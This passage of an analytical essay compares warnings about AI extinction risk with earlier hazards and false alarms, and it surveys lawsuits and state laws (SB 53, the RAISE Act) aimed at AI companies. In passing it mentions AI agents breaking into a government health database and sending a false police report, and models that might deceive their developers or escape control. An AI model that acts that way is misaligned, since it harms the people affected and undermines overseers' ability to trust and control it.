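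| PFAS | Animal tests and workers' babies | Workers and people who drink polluted water | Very slowly | Very little |
| Opioids | Reports of abuse | Patients and other users | Partly, with treatment | That the drug was less addictive |
| Climate change (Exxon) | Forecasts from physics | Everyone, unequally | Hardly, for centuries | Doubt from executives, though scientists published |
| Nuclear accidents | Engineering estimates | People near the plant or downwind | Slowly | That accidents were very unlikely |
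| Recombinant DNA | Argument | Possibly everyone | Perhaps not | An open warning, then a pause |
| AI extinction | Argument, experiments on models, expert judgment | Everyone | No | Warnings, while still building |

No industry matches AI in every column. Climate change is the closest match for the hazard, and recombinant DNA is the closest match for the warnings. Tobacco matches AI extinction risk less well than either, and is mainly useful as an example of how a company behaves once it has decided to deceive people.

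### The warnings that proved wrong

All but one of the precedents in the table are hazards that turned out to be real. People remember asbestos and leaded petrol because the warnings were right and the companies ignored them, but mostly forget warnings that proved wrong. Anyone who judges a new warning by the famous cases will therefore overestimate how likely it is to be true.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the best-known collection of such cases, has this problem. The first volume, published in 2001, contained only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. The editors had invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. The second volume, published in 2013, is more varied, and PreventionWeb notes that five of its stories show the benefits of responding quickly. Guest cites the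 collection as a reason to think that AI companies are knowingly misleading people. Its cases show that companies sometimes hide dangers, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because they were chosen largely because someone had failed to heed a warning.

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called needless scares and checked each against the current science.

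| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| It was a false alarm | 4 |

The 28 real dangers include asbestos in schools, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke, so industries and their defenders have a poor record of spotting false alarms. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

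Their definition makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later became highly confident that the danger didn't exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism therefore doesn't count, although it was wrong and frightened British parents out of vaccinating their children. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were false, the list would contain 15 false alarms and 28 real dangers. Recombinant DNA research isn't among the 88 cases, though it arguably fits the definition. The list also covers only warnings that someone had called a scare, so no one can use it to estimate how often warnings in general come true.

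A fairer test would start with warnings that someone listed before knowing how they would turn out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes one such attempt. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took an earlier researcher's list of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 and judged decades later whether the warnings had proved true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. On that measure, AI researchers' warnings deserve more weight than most. But Mazur's cases involved health risks of particular technologies, which scientists could measure, and a forecast of extinction doesn't come from ordinary research in that sense. Mazur also warns that a false alarm wastes money, frightens people and damages the credibility regulators will need for the next one.

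Among past false alarms, the swine flu scare of 1976 is probably the closest to the case of AI, because it also rested on a forecast. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, one died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Several theories about flu cycles suggested that a pandemic was due. The experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Around 40 million Americans got the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among vaccinated people and killed some of them. The pandemic never arrived. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm but don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

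One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 letter from AI company staff, similarly calls for governments to have the tools to slow AI development before anyone decides to use them. Officials in 1976 rejected the stockpile because they thought people would start dying before the vaccine could reach the public. The same objection applies to AI if a dangerous system could do its damage before governments can agree that they have seen a clear sign of danger.

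## Lawsuits modelled on the tobacco cases

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to pay hundreds of billions of dollars and made their internal documents public. Lawyers are now bringing similar cases against AI companies. The approach suits people who say a chatbot injured them, but it is hard to apply to extinction because that harm hasn't happened.

### What the tobacco plaintiffs had to prove

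Someone who sues for fraud normally has to show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about something important, knew it was false, and harmed a person who relied on it. For four decades after 1954, smokers who sued nearly always lost. The companies persuaded juries with two arguments that were hard to reconcile: that nobody had proved cigarettes caused the smoker's illness, and that everyone knew the risks and smokers had accepted them.

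In the 1990s, states avoided the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke by suing to recover the states' own spending on treating sick smokers. The federal government's racketeering case rested on mail and wire fraud. The government had to prove a deliberate scheme to deceive people, but not that any particular smoker had believed a lie. It also had to show that the companies were likely to keep breaking the law. An appeals court had already ruled that the government couldn't take the companies' past profits, so when it won in 2006, it got corrections and court orders instead of a large payment.

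Plaintiffs used the tobacco companies' internal documents to prove what the companies had known, which was the hardest thing to prove. The documents also had a longer effect than the settlement money. The companies recovered much of the cost of the 1998 settlement by raising cigarette prices, but any later plaintiff could use a memo that had come out in an earlier case.

### The social media trials

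Two American juries found against social media companies in March 2026. In New Mexico, where the state had accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, the jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing products that a young woman said had addicted her as a child, and awarded her about $6 million. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey, who said that month that Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment had arrived.

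The larger award was roughly one day's revenue for Meta, so the money alone won't change much unless many more plaintiffs win. The legal approach may matter more. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over the companies' own design choices and promises. AI companies have less protection because a chatbot writes its own replies. According to Stan, courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

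### People who say a chatbot injured them

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law still listed two of the cases as active in mid-February, perhaps because the parties hadn't finished the paperwork.

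A settlement compensates a family sooner and spares them a trial, but it can keep evidence out of public view. Minnesota insisted on getting the tobacco companies' documents before it settled. A grieving parent has much less power than a state to make that demand, and less reason to make it.

OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits by June. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 more complaints in September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety.

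The most important similarity between these plaintiffs and the smokers is that both can point to an injury. But when a user commits a crime, the user's decision comes between the product and the victim. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a "product". If a court accepted the second argument, much of the law on defective products wouldn't apply. One victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

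### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued CEO Sam Altman personally. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the company knowingly marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including deception, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Under Florida's consumer protection law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer and leave that person worse off. This is easier to prove than fraud because the state doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. The penalty can reach $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

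Florida cites marketing that it considers misleading, such as the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The harms it lists include suicides and the Florida State shooting, which killed two people and injured six. To show that OpenAI knew about the risks, the state cites employees who said the company had rushed its testing of GPT-4o. It alleges that OpenAI spent one week on this testing instead of months so that it could launch a day before Google. These are allegations, and OpenAI told PYMNTS that it was "committed to getting this right" and had put protections in place for minors (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*).

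Florida's other evidence of what OpenAI knew includes a 2023 technical report in which the company acknowledged that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI published that report, so it's hard to say the company hid the problem from everyone. But few parents read technical reports, and a company can still mislead its customers through advertising that leaves out what it tells researchers.

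The state has no archive like the tobacco papers. Much of its account of OpenAI comes from journalists and former staff, and some comes from Musk's lawsuit against the company. In that trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury, and a former board member, Tasha McCauley, described a "toxic culture of lying". Evidence from one lawsuit also helped others in the tobacco cases. Getting evidence from the company can be slow, though. In July, The New York Times and 16 other media organizations asked a court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence in their suits against it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

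Florida claims that ChatGPT is defectively designed, arguing in part that OpenAI and Altman released it knowing that it could, "according to them", cause human extinction. This argument is weak when applied to a chatbot, because Altman's 2015 warning was about superhuman machines.

Another allegation in the complaint is closer to the tobacco cases. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might turn against humanity. Florida alleges that the team got 1 or 2 percent, mostly on old hardware. If that is right, OpenAI gave the public false reassurance about extinction risk. But the promise was a lie only if OpenAI never intended to keep it, and it would be difficult to find a customer who was harmed by believing it.

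The case spent the summer in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He argued in his motion that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an order: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

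In June, Florida accused OpenAI of concealing danger, and in September it used OpenAI's public warnings as evidence. Both accusations could be true because they mostly concern different dangers. A company could be frank about the risks of superintelligence and still mislead parents about what its chatbot says to teenagers.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

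In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits quote the executives at length and then add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Their case depends on the companies' statements being true, whereas tobacco plaintiffs had to prove that the companies' public statements were false. The nonprofits cite Amodei's 25 percent estimate and a filing from the same week in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

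The evidence is stronger against some companies than others. As evidence against Meta, the nonprofits quote Mark Zuckerberg on "many important concerns", including keeping control of superintelligence, which is much milder than anything they have from Amodei. A company that has said less about the danger is therefore harder to sue this way, so if the nonprofits win, other executives may conclude that they should stop warning people.

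The plaintiffs also need an injury of their own. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending its resources to counter a harmful practice. That probably explains why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. They also describe real incidents, such as AI agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to Philadelphia's police. But the nonprofits aren't the organizations those agents broke into, and a break-in is far less serious than extinction.

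### Where the model breaks for extinction

| What plaintiffs try to show | Tobacco | Injuries linked to chatbots | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement | Decades of denial and doubt | Claims that the product is safe | Hard to find, since several companies warn of the risk |
| Knowledge | Internal memos | Staff accounts and the companies' own reports | Executives' public estimates |
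| Harm | Sick and dead smokers | Injured users and victims of violence | None yet |

Executives' public warnings make it difficult to accuse them of hiding the risk of extinction, but the warnings support an accusation of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk with other people's safety. An executive who has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25 percent can't easily claim to have been unaware of the risk. The company could still argue that the risk was justified, because AI brings large benefits or because a less careful rival would otherwise build the same systems first. It could also say that the estimate is about future systems and that its current ones are safe.

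Proving that an AI company was reckless would not prove that it had harmed anyone, however. A driver who speeds through a village without hitting anyone may have broken the law, but no villager can claim compensation for an injury. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

Fear of a lawsuit is also a poor deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk. Insurance would normally help close this gap, which is why Anthropic's admission about insurers matters.

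Florida and the nonprofits are asking for a court order to stop, which can in principle come before the harm. But judges usually want evidence that serious harm is likely, and even Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction may not satisfy them, since it is about future systems. Judges may also feel that lawmakers should decide the future of an entire technology. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before a particular release, would be easier to justify and enforce.

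### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act could bring out

Two state laws could reveal some of what AI companies know without anyone having to be injured first. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in annual revenue have to:

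- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

The duty to report on internal use is probably the most valuable of these. Insiders most fear systems that help build their successors, and a company can use such a system for months before the public sees it.

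SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For extinction risk, this is the closest equivalent to the case against the tobacco companies, and it doesn't require a customer who was harmed, which a lawsuit over extinction risk would otherwise lack. The law could well cover a false claim about how much computing power a company devotes to safety. The fine is very small for a large AI company, but an investigation could uncover documents.

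The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to think their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and the company can't punish them for it or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These rules give employees some of what the 2024 letter asked for after the dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. But the law doesn't protect someone who goes to the press, as Jeffrey Wigand did. A researcher like Coxon, who trained models, might not be covered either.

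New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act seems to rely on the state's general employment law to protect whistleblowers instead of adding protections like California's.

Both laws depend on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to keep the full version for five years, and a plaintiff could ask a court for it. The laws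 mostly produce documents that companies write for officials. Yeaman wrote his memo on nicotine for his colleagues, and getting a similar memo from an AI company would still take a leak, an investigation or a lawsuit.
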